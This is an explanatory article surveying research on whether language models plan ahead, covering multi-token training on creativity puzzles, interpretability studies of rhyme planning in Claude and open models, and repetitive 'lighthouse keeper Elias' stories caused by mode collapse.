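The natural way to produce a trio is to choose a parent, pick two of its children, and write the children followed by the parent. This requires knowing only which children belong to which parent.

Next-token training instead splits the trio "shoes, spies, sneakers" into three exercises:

1. With no earlier words, predict "shoes".
2. Given "shoes", predict "spies".
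3. Given "shoes" and "spies", predict "sneakers".

The third exercise is easy. As in the path puzzle, the model is given the true earlier words during training, so it can look up the word linked to both without having chosen "sneakers" beforehand. Nagarajan and colleagues call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Models tend to learn simple rules early in training. Once the lookup works, the loss on the last word is close to zero, and the one token that names the plan no longer trains the model to plan.

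The second exercise is then the difficult one, because without the parent as a guide, the model has to learn directly which children are siblings. Suppose there are 100 parents with 50 children each. The network has 100 × 50 = 5,000 parent-child links, but 100 × 50 × 49 = 245,000 ordered pairs of siblings. A learner that goes through the parent needs enough examples to cover the links, whereas one that learns the pairs separately has 49 times as many facts to learn. With m parents and n children each, there are mn links and roughly mn² pairs, so the disadvantage of having no plan grows with the number of children per parent.

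The paper's default network has 5 parents with 500 children each, which makes 2,500 parent-child links and about 1.25 million ordered pairs of siblings. The largest model trained on 50,000 trios, which include each link about forty times on average but cover at most 4 percent of the pairs.

A next-token model doesn't have to learn the slow way. After "shoes" it could internally recall "sneakers" and pick another word linked to it, and the resulting probabilities would be exactly right. The argument is about what training is likely to find once the lookup removes much of the reason to represent the parent early. This account of learning is plausible but needs experiments to support it.

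### Training without the earlier words

One way to block the shortcut is teacherless training, a form of multi-token training that replaces the true answer in the model's input with dummy symbols. The model then has to predict every token of the answer from the prompt alone. It can't find "sneakers" by looking up what connects "shoes" and "spies", because neither word is in its input. Choosing the parent at the start now helps with all three predictions.

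Nagarajan and colleagues trained some models on both this objective and next-token prediction, and others on next-token prediction alone. Both kinds of model wrote their answers one token at a time, from left to right. The comparison therefore separates the effect of training from the effect of writing in sequence, which critics of language models often conflate.

The largest model tested was Gemma v1 2B, a small Google model with two billion parameters. Multi-token training raised its score on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks. The researchers had chosen the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each training step, to suit next-token training. Tuning it for multi-token training widened the gap. The next-token models lost points mostly because they copied training examples, and models given multi-token training copied much less.

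Each training example began with its own string of random letters, which let the researchers test whether multi-token training just makes memorising harder, without helping the model to plan. When they gave the multi-token model a string from the training data, it reproduced the matching example perfectly. It had memorised the examples and could still write new answers when given a new string.

The researchers also reversed the sibling task so that the parent came first. If the shortcut explains the low scores, this should help next-token training, because the model can then choose a parent and read it while picking the children. It did help, but the model still scored far below a multi-token model trained on the original, harder order. A multi-token model trained on the reversed order scored highest. Word order therefore explains only part of the gap. The other three tasks have no easier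 order, because no point in a triangle or loop naturally comes first.

Teacherless training brought much smaller gains, or none, with a smaller model, an 86-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Nagarajan and colleagues think small networks have trouble learning from this objective, which fits earlier findings. On the construction tasks, small models trained to predict several tokens at once copied slightly more from the training data, though their scores were no lower.

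The researchers also compared GPT-2 with a diffusion model of about the same size, whose training also requires it to predict many positions together. In the paper, the diffusion model scores higher on all four tasks, by up to a factor of five. The conference slides by Wu, Raghunathan and colleagues, also titled *Roll the dice and look before you leap*, instead report that diffusion is better on every task except sibling discovery, which "appears too easy". Because a diffusion model also generates text differently from GPT-2, this comparison is weaker evidence about the training objective than the one with Gemma.

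Only one experiment in the paper used ordinary prose. The researchers trained GPT-2 models of several sizes to summarise news articles and had each model write five summaries of the same article. At a given level of quality, the larger models wrote slightly more varied summaries after multi-token training. The smaller ones did not, and on a second set of articles the effect was inconsistent. This is a weak test because a summary leaves little room for invention, but it suggests that a fivefold gain on a puzzle may become very small in real text.

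### Variety without random sampling

In these experiments, Nagarajan and colleagues used random strings to introduce randomness through the input instead of through token sampling, a method they call seed-conditioning. During training, they put a meaningless string, usually ten random capital letters, before each example. They then gave the trained model a new string each time they wanted a new answer.

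With these seeds, the models wrote varied answers even under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the answers vary only when the seed changes. There are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possible ten-letter strings.

Seeds greatly improved Gemma's score. Without them, it scored close to zero even with random sampling, because it kept writing the same valid answer. With them, greedy decoding did about as well as temperature sampling, and in some settings a seeded model scored highest. Longer seeds helped more. In a separate analysis of GPT-2 on the sibling task, seeds made the answers more varied but did little to reduce copying, whereas multi-token training increased variety and reduced copying.

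Nagarajan and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Without a seed, a model has to work on many puns at once in order to write one. Its probabilities for the first word have to cover every pun it might write, and if the program draws "shoes", its next probabilities have to cover every pun about shoes. A seed could let the model settle on a single pun at the start and make the linked decisions together. But the researchers say they do not understand why seeds work at all. They paired strings with examples arbitrarily, and the model might have learned only which string went with which example.

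Vansh Bansal's independent reproduction of the GPT-2 experiments helped show that part of the advantage of seeds came from a software default, top-k sampling with k set to 50. The sibling and triangle tasks have hundreds of symbols, so that limit excluded many valid answers, and seeds could bring some of them back. That setting doesn't explain the results for Gemma or for the construction tasks. However, seeds did not help the diffusion model and made no difference to the variety of news summaries.

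Seed-conditioning also requires special training, but some later work gets variety from random input without that training. *Moir* (2026) tested OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter assistant model, by having it generate text from an empty prompt. Over 52 percent of its outputs began with the same token, a marker that opens the assistant's turn. With a single random token placed in front, the most common first token appeared in only 0.66 percent of outputs. This shows that a random start can vary a model's openings, which is easier than making it write varied and coherent jokes. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes a prompt meant to get the same benefit through instructions alone. It tells the model to begin with a random string and use the whole string to guide its choices.

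A related method replaces random strings with labels for different ways of solving a problem. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, trained models on a number puzzle with examples of two search methods. Even when the examples were evenly balanced, the models tended to stick to one method on any given problem. Suppose one method solves a problem half the time and the other never does, and the model has four attempts:

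- With two attempts by each method, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.
- If the model picks a method at random each time, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.25, and the chance is 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68.
- If the model picks one method at random and keeps to it, the chance is half of 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.47.

Labeling each training example with its method lets the user divide attempts evenly among the methods. On mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with these labels did as well in 256 attempts as an ordinarily trained model did in 1,024. The benefit remained after reinforcement learning. These problems have right answers, so the results concern variety in problem-solving more than invention. They do show that the lack of variety extends well beyond the toy puzzles.

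With seed-conditioning and greedy decoding, the only random step is choosing the seed, before the first word, so the complaint that a language model just rolls dice for every word doesn't apply. Nagarajan and colleagues measured only the models' outputs, so we can't tell from their results whether a seeded model represents the punchline before it writes the setup.

### How much the puzzles say about real writing

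Nagarajan and colleagues describe next-token training as inefficient at these tasks, but they don't claim that it makes them impossible. Their next-token models did learn, but less well from the same number of examples, and the researchers expect the gap to shrink with enough data. In one test on the sibling task, multi-token training came close to the best achievable score as the number of examples grew, while next-token training still fell short. It is hard to say whether current models have seen enough real puns to close the gap. They are trained on trillions of words, but few of those words belong to puns, and words can be connected in an enormous number of ways.

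The models in the study were also small and are now old. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning or written-out reasoning, both of which are now standard. A model that reasons in writing could write down "sneakers" first and then look for a setup, which would turn the hard order of the sibling task into the easy one. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that a model can efficiently search a very large space by writing out candidates, but that is a conjecture. The tasks also cover only some of the skills that creativity needs. Sibling discovery, for example, does not test whether a model can tell which connections are funny.

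The researchers defend their toy tasks by arguing that failure on a minimal task guarantees failure on more complex ones, but later work by one of them gives a reason to doubt this. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, returned to the path puzzle. When the map of paths is in the prompt and changes with every example, next-token models fail even on tiny maps. In the new version, the model memorised one fixed map during training. Next-token models then found paths they had never seen from end to end, on maps with up to 50,000 points. They could learn the hard first step even when training covered none of the later steps.

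The model seems to succeed because its internal representations of points on the same path through the map lie close together, although the training examples of connections only showed neighbouring points. It can therefore find the first step by picking the candidate nearest to the goal, without tracing the whole path. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this kind of memory could help a model find new links between scattered facts, and so support some types of creativity. Puns also draw on memorised knowledge, so this result is more encouraging for them than the original puzzle was. It does not overturn the sibling result, however, because there too the network was in the model's memory, and next-token training still lagged behind.

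The shortcut seems to be only part of the problem. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failure on maps with two paths. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50 percent, the same as guessing, however much data the model received. When the model was trained to predict one extra token ahead, it reached 100 percent with half a million examples. They then removed the shortcut by building a branching map in which every step requires a decision, so the model can't infer the next step from the previous one. Next-token training then began to improve with more data, as the argument predicts, but multi-token training still did better in most settings.

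Huang and colleagues attribute this second advantage to how the training signal reaches the network. In a simplified two-layer model, they prove that predicting the later token gives the first layer a clear signal of its own. That layer learns to identify the end of the path, and the second layer then works backwards from it, much as a pun writer works backwards from the punchline. Under next-token training, the two layers' signals are entangled, and this solution is hard to learn.

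Multi-token training helps much more on some tasks than on others. In the same study, accuracy rose from 10 to 87 percent on a logic problem called 3-SAT, but only from 60 to 65 percent on a number puzzle. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) found that the best result on a block-stacking problem rose from 78 percent with ordinary training to 86 percent with an improved multi-token method. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that existing multi-token methods failed on some versions of the path puzzle and made models noticeably worse at predicting the immediate next token. Models trained to predict their own next internal state solved every version tested.

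*Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) reused all four creativity tasks for a different purpose. It compared a full model's predictions with those of a much shallower add-on, then shifted the output towards or away from tokens to which the add-on gave high probability. Adjusting this shift together with temperature gave significantly higher scores on every task than adjusting temperature alone. Shifting towards the add-on's predictions improved results on the discovery tasks and reduced copying, while shifting away improved results on the construction tasks. In a separate test on short stories, a slight shift away gave the best overall rating, although the judge was another language model. The study did not repeat the comparison between next-token and multi-token training, so it supports using the tasks as tests more than it supports the original conclusion.

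Aditi Raghunathan, one of the paper's four authors, has since stated that conclusion more strongly. In the abstract of her invited talk at ICLR 2026, *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, she calls standard generation "fundamentally myopic" and writes that next-token learning "fails to plan" on these tasks. The experiments support a weaker claim, that models trained on next-token prediction learned to produce new and varied answers less efficiently than models trained with the alternatives. They do not show that a model trained this way cannot plan, and other researchers have found evidence of planning inside such models. Her section of a later white paper, *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026), fits the evidence better. She writes there that the learning objective matters for acquiring this kind of behaviour, and she limits the finding to the controlled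 tasks.

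## Whether models choose a rhyme before they write the line

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised this, writing a sensible line about hunger and choosing a rhyme only at the last word, or it could have planned the line, choosing "rabbit" first and then finding words that led to it.

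We can't tell from the couplet alone whether the model planned its rhyme or improvised it, because improvisation also produces good rhymes. The evidence has to come from the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token to predict the next one. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but a search of its internal workings found no evidence of a plan. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Anthropic's researchers had expected to find improvisation in Claude as well.

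### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

Individual activations are hard to interpret, so for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues trained a second network to imitate part of Claude using 30 million "features". Many of these respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular word or sound. They then traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit".

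Some of the most important features were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit".

This tracing describes the imitation network, so the researchers checked it by steering Claude itself, changing its activations while it ran. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and the words before it changed too, giving "His hunger was a powerful habit". The word "like" had depended on the plan to end with "rabbit", because the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which suit a line ending in an animal but not one ending in "habit".

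The researchers could also make the model end the line with a word unrelated to the poem. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

In a broader test, researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", Claude normally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme, but Claude still wrote a grammatical line that led to it. Some lines were awkward, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot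 named Claude.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan. They also say that their tracing method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. The couplet shows that a language model can plan a rhyme, but the study gives only a rough idea of how often Claude does.

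### Predicting a later word and planning for it

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used the Claude result to define latent planning by two conditions, forward and backward planning. (Ameisen also worked on the Claude study.) In forward planning, the model has an internal representation of a later word, and that representation causes it to produce the word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned one.

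They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model would be planning forward if it already represented "Austin" when it reached "Texas", and removing that representation stopped it from writing "Austin" later. But it probably wouldn't have worked backwards from "Austin" to choose "is", because "is" would come next whatever the capital was called.

Much of the earlier research relied on a weaker test. Researchers trained a probe, a small program that uses a model's activations to predict what the model will write later, and some treated a successful probe as evidence of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen object that if a model only ever counted 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead even though the model would need no plan. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

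They demonstrated the problem by giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for a second sentence that introduced an animal. Using the activations at the end of the prompt, a probe could often predict which of four animals would appear. On Llama-3 8B, it scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had stored its choice there, the animal should have changed to match, but it did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases in every model tested. The sentences also gave little sign of planning. One introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

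A later word may be predictable from what a model computes now, even if the model isn't preparing for that word. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) proposed that computations for the next token may happen to be informative about later ones too, an explanation they called "breadcrumbs". The alternative is "pre-caching", in which the model computes something now because it will be useful later. They found little pre-caching in GPT-2 but more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested the idea on Gemma 2 by predicting up to five tokens further ahead. Pre-cached features contributed less to these predictions than features that directly served the next token, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation.

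The same caution applies to newer tools that describe activations in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, considers the carrot couplet their clearest demonstration. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Even a faithful description would show only that the activation contained information about the rhyme. Showing that the model used that information requires an intervention such as steering.

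### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a very short test of backward planning. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write the article before the job title. "An" is right only because "accountant" comes next.

Hanna and Ameisen gave 458 descriptions of jobs and objects to Qwen-3 models, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba. All the models usually chose "a", the more common article, when it was correct. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never chose "an". Larger models did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80 percent of the time. In a similar task about dogs leaving a group, small models worked out that one dog remained but did not use that answer when choosing the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

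The researchers found that features for the coming word, such as "accountant", were already active before the models wrote "a" or "an". Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" in cases they had originally gotten right. Multiplying the features by five greatly improved accuracy on cases the models had gotten wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because a model can write "a" by default, without a plan.

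The "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" mostly through other features that promote "a" or "an", rather than directly, as a word association might. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the feature while holding all the others fixed, and the effect became much weaker. The model might still treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case it would have nothing to plan. This is less plausible in the dogs example, since "is 1" is hardly a fixed phrase.

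In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues found a similar effect in 23 open models. They used pairs of answers that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". When they steered the models towards the other answer at the end of the question, the models changed the article to suit the new noun before writing that noun.

They also ran a small experiment that helps show whether steering changes a planned word directly or only by changing the words before it. They asked Gemma3 27B, a larger Google model, how many of seven keys were left after four were lost, and had it complete "Now there". Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93 percent of its answers and "1" in 58 percent. When the researchers typed "is" themselves, without steering, the model never answered "1", which suggests that the change of verb alone didn't cause the change of number.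 This was one of the prompts where steering worked best, and across the whole set it changed the number only occasionally.

These plans cover only the next word or two. The second line of a couplet is longer than that, so a rhyme chosen early can influence more words.

### Couplets in open models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler steering method than Anthropic's, which let them test many more models. They tested 23, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters and including both base models and models with post-training. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they collected 85 first lines to calculate the steering and 20 to test it. To steer from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they averaged a model's activations over the lines ending in each sound, subtracted the "-ick" average from the "-ain" average, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token.

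When researchers steered a model towards a different rhyme at the last word of the first line, the second line usually switched to the new rhyme. In most models, this happened about as often as the model rhymed successfully without steering. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. For example, after a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

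If steering a model at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, that is weak evidence that the model planned the rhyme, because the steering is rather like replacing that word with one that has a different sound. A model that improvised could use the altered sound from the first line when it reached the rhyming word.

Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the rest of the second line led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving a fragment such as "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model fill in the missing word. Without the first line, only the fragment could make a word like "trick" likely. All the models produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance. The couplet's shared topic could explain part of this, since a line about night makes a following line about light more likely. But fragments of steered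 lines also led to their new rhyme about as often as fragments of ordinary lines led to theirs, although the original first line had not changed.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3 than Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. They generated 985 first lines and looked at how the models completed them. The larger models usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending directed the model's attention back to the first line, from which it retrieved the rhyme sound.

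Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme in about 40 percent of cases for the larger models, which meets the paper's definition of forward planning. The test for backward planning used two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written under steering, with the last word removed from each. If the model had adapted its wording to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered version. With steering still on, it produced the new rhyme about equally often after both, so the changed wording did not fit the new rhyme any better.

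The two tests differ because Maar and colleagues asked whether a line's wording alone indicates its rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme during the test. That push may have limited how much the wording could affect the result. In a few couplets, Hanna and Ameisen did find features for a specific upcoming word. When they used these features to steer ordinary stories, the models sometimes produced a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". The larger models did this more often, so they may plan the last few words of a line even when they don't plan all of it.

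### Where models keep the rhyme

Claude's activations at the line break represented the rhyme it planned to use. Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters in *Where's the Plan?*. They first trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. The probes predicted it better in the largest models of all three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3.

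To test whether the models used this information, they copied activations from one run of a model into another, a method called activation patching. They paired lines that differed only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". If the rhyme depends on the activations at the line break, copying those from the "fear" version into the "fright" version should make the model rhyme the next line with "fear".

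Copying the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 67 percent of lines in Gemma-3-27B, but in 0 to 7 percent in the other 13 models, even where the probes had predicted the rhyme well. Copying the activations at the last word of the first line instead changed the rhyme in 75 percent of lines in the largest Llama model and 76 percent in the largest Qwen model. Those two models had information about the rhyme at the line break, but used the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme.

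In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moved from the last word of the first line to the line break about halfway through the model's layers. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. These heads accounted for about 90 percent of the largest effect Ma and Rui could get by replacing everything at the line break in a single layer. But the experiment used only five pairs of lines. It also measured only the final rhyme, so it doesn't show whether the model chose the earlier words to suit that rhyme.

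In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested whether Anthropic's result holds in four much smaller open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering at the line break had a strong effect, but on the first word of the next line rather than the rhyme word. When Jacopin injected "around" into Gemma 2 2B, the next line began with "around" in 703 of 720 cases. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ended with the poem's original rhyme.

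That experiment depended on finding the right features to steer. Jacopin's method tended to find features that make a model write a word immediately, so it could have missed a plan stored in other features. Jacopin therefore also used patching, which doesn't require finding features, but only on Gemma 2 2B, because the Llama model did not rhyme reliably enough on the prompts the test required. Jacopin copied in the activations at the line break from a poem identical except for the rhyme word just before the break. The next line switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The test could have detected a rate of about 1.4 percent. Jacopin concludes that the Claude result was "not recovered" at this scale, but explicitly does not call it refuted.

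### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Effect on the rhyme | Effect on the words before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Injecting a word at the line break made it the ending in 70% of cases | The line changed to fit the new ending |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in all models | Steered lines pointed to the new rhyme |
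| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | New rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models | Wording changed but suited the new rhyme no better |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Patching the line break worked in 67% of lines for Gemma-3-27B, 0 to 7% for the rest | Not measured |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B (patching test) | Patching the line break gave 11 of 1,260 new rhymes, against 4 without it | Occasionally changed the line's first word |

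Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues conclude that models with as few as 1 billion parameters plan, but they mostly steered at the last word of the first line. Jacopin finds no plan at the line break in models of similar size. When Maar and colleagues steered at the line break, they found a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. A small model can therefore carry the rhyme sound forward from the first line without storing a decision at the line break.

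Size probably explains part of the remaining difference. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models in his study, and Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning improve with size in Qwen-3. But size can't explain all of it, since Llama's 70-billion-parameter model showed almost no effect at the line break, while Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model showed a large one. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause lies in Gemma's design or its training.

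Newer Claude models also seem to plan rhymes. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 Anthropic published work on the J-space, its name for a set of internal patterns that are each linked to a word or concept. One couplet began "The soldier marched into the night". *Researchers Just Unlocked AI's Black Box* (Banyan Hill) reports that swapping the planned word "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "the coming fight" to "morning light". *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* (The Decoder) reports that when the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently but could no longer compose rhymes. The suppression result is more informative than the swap because it suggests that Claude normally relies on these patterns, rather than only responding when someone alters them. It is less specific to planning,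 though, since Claude also lost the ability to summarise and to reason in several steps.

The studies also differ in what they count as a plan. Planning to end on an "-ight" sound is less specific than planning to end on "night", and Maar and colleagues found plans for a specific word much harder to influence. Steering between "light" and "night" changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma3 27B. Hanna and Ameisen apply the strictest standard, which requires the planned ending to also make the model write a line that suits it. Both "an accountant" and Claude's "rabbit" meet that standard, but most of the open models' couplets meet only a weaker one.

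### A planned word and a chosen word

The rhyme experiments are evidence against the claim that models produce coherent text only by chaining words together, without ever planning ahead. At least one model prepared an ending before it began the line, and it wrote a different line when researchers changed that ending.

Training to predict one token at a time can produce the ability to plan a rhyme, since Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break worked in the base versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B as well as in the post-trained versions. Planning scores were generally higher after post-training, which may therefore strengthen the ability. Hanna and Ameisen suggest an explanation consistent with the argument that next-token training is short-sighted. During pre-training, a model that fails to plan ahead and predict "an" is still given the correct article before it has to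 predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistakes, so the training may favor planning more.

It is harder to say whether Claude chose "rabbit". The experiment comes close to the test proposed earlier for a sceptic, which is whether a model represents an intended effect before it writes the word. Claude represented "rabbit" in advance, along with an alternative, "habit". But the features that Lindsey and colleagues found stand for words, and their results don't show that Claude represented what the word would do for a reader, such as making the line funny. A poet might choose "rabbit" for that effect, or simply because it rhymes and rabbits eat carrots, and the second reason is enough to explain Claude's line.

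The plan also does not show a stable preference. The model chose "rabbit" in one couplet, about a hungry character and a carrot. Evidence of a preference would be a model repeatedly favouring certain words or subjects when the prompt gives it no reason to. An open request for a story would test this better than a couplet, because a couplet's first line rules out nearly every possible ending.

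## Why models asked for any story write nearly the same one

A chat assistant asked to "Write a story", with no subject, setting or style specified, will quite often write about a lighthouse. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four models five requests of this kind, 1,000 times per request, and collected 20,000 stories. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2 percent of them, "keeper" in 48.1 percent and the name "Elias" in 26.5 percent.

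The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OLMo 7B Thinking, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. All four are small, which kept the cost to 180 dollars. Hamilton and Mimno saw the same habits in larger models from the same families. *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (Cole, 2026) reports that the software engineer Daniel May got similar stories from Grok and DeepSeek. May also found an "Elias Thorne" on Amazon, credited with cancer handbooks, a guide to YouTube and a thriller.

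Researchers call this mode collapse, meaning that a model's output concentrates on a few answers when many would be acceptable. An open request shows it more clearly than a couplet can, because nothing in "Write a story" suggests a coastal setting.

### Eleven words and four models

To find the recurring words, Hamilton and Mimno had another model list the characters' names, settings and occupations in every story. They kept the words that at least half of the models used, then applied a statistical cut-off to select the most common. Eleven words remained: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven occupations, and "lighthouse". At least one of the eleven appears in 88.3 percent of the stories. That figure is high partly because the researchers picked the words for being common in these same stories, so it is remarkable only when compared with other text.

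The stories differ in their details. In one by Gemini, Elias tends a lighthouse that signals to the stars, and its lamp is a captured nebula. Claude's stories varied less, and it titled 56 percent of them "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The paper's summary mentions "little difference between models", which is fair for the eleven words as a group, but each model uses different ones most often. The table shows how often five of the words occur per million words of each model's stories.

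| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

The name Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's. Claude rarely uses any of the three names but writes about lighthouses more often than the other models do.

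### The search through the training data

Lighthouses and the name "Elias" are much more common in language models' stories than in human fiction, so the models don't seem to be simply reproducing the most common patterns in human writing. Hamilton and Mimno found "Elias" about 900 times as often in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. Lighthouses are rare in amateur fiction, appearing in 235 of 272,600 stories from a Reddit forum where people write to a prompt. At that rate, 20,000 stories would include about 17 that mention a lighthouse, but the models wrote more than 10,000 that do.

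These comparisons aren't quite fair, because a Reddit writer answers a particular prompt, usually one unrelated to the sea, and a novelist has no prompt at all. People told to "write a story" on the spot might also fall back on a few stock ideas. Still, they would be very unlikely to choose lighthouses often enough to close a gap that large.

The next step was to check the training data, which is public for only one of the four models, OLMo. The table gives the rates per million words in the novels, in the fiction in OLMo's pre-training text, in the fiction in its post-training data, and in the stories of all four models together.

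| Word | Novels | Pre-training fiction | Post-training fiction | Models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 1,495 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 198 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

Frequency in the pre-training text cannot explain the habit. The post-training data seem a more likely source of the names, but only 3,053 of their 78,958 stories contain any of the eleven words. Much of the rest is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and several of the topics include adult content and crude jokes.

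The words become more common in the later stages of post-training. They appear in 3.0 percent of the stories the model learns to imitate, 8.0 percent of those in the preference data and 10.9 percent of those in the reinforcement-learning data. This is the best clue in the study, but where the data held a chosen answer and a rejected one, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen one. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, the preference data would not have trained the model to favour lighthouses.

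Hamilton and Mimno guess that post-training may push models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which would rule out many of the stories in the data and leave inoffensive ones, such as those about a kindly lighthouse keeper. They leave the question to future work. Hamilton gave Cole a second conjecture, based on WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The name "Elias" appears in 166 of them, in stories of the familiar kind. Hamilton suggested that models trained on WildChat picked up the style, developers used those models to write new training data, and the style spread "like a virus".

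Inheritance would explain why rival companies' models share a habit, but not how something so rare in the data became so common in the output. A safety filter might explain that. The two conjectures are compatible, but neither has been tested directly. *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026) notes that the paper does not show that WildChat alone caused the pattern. Nobody has found a reward that explains the lighthouse, although a known reward explains ChatGPT's goblins.

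### Plots that repeat in different words

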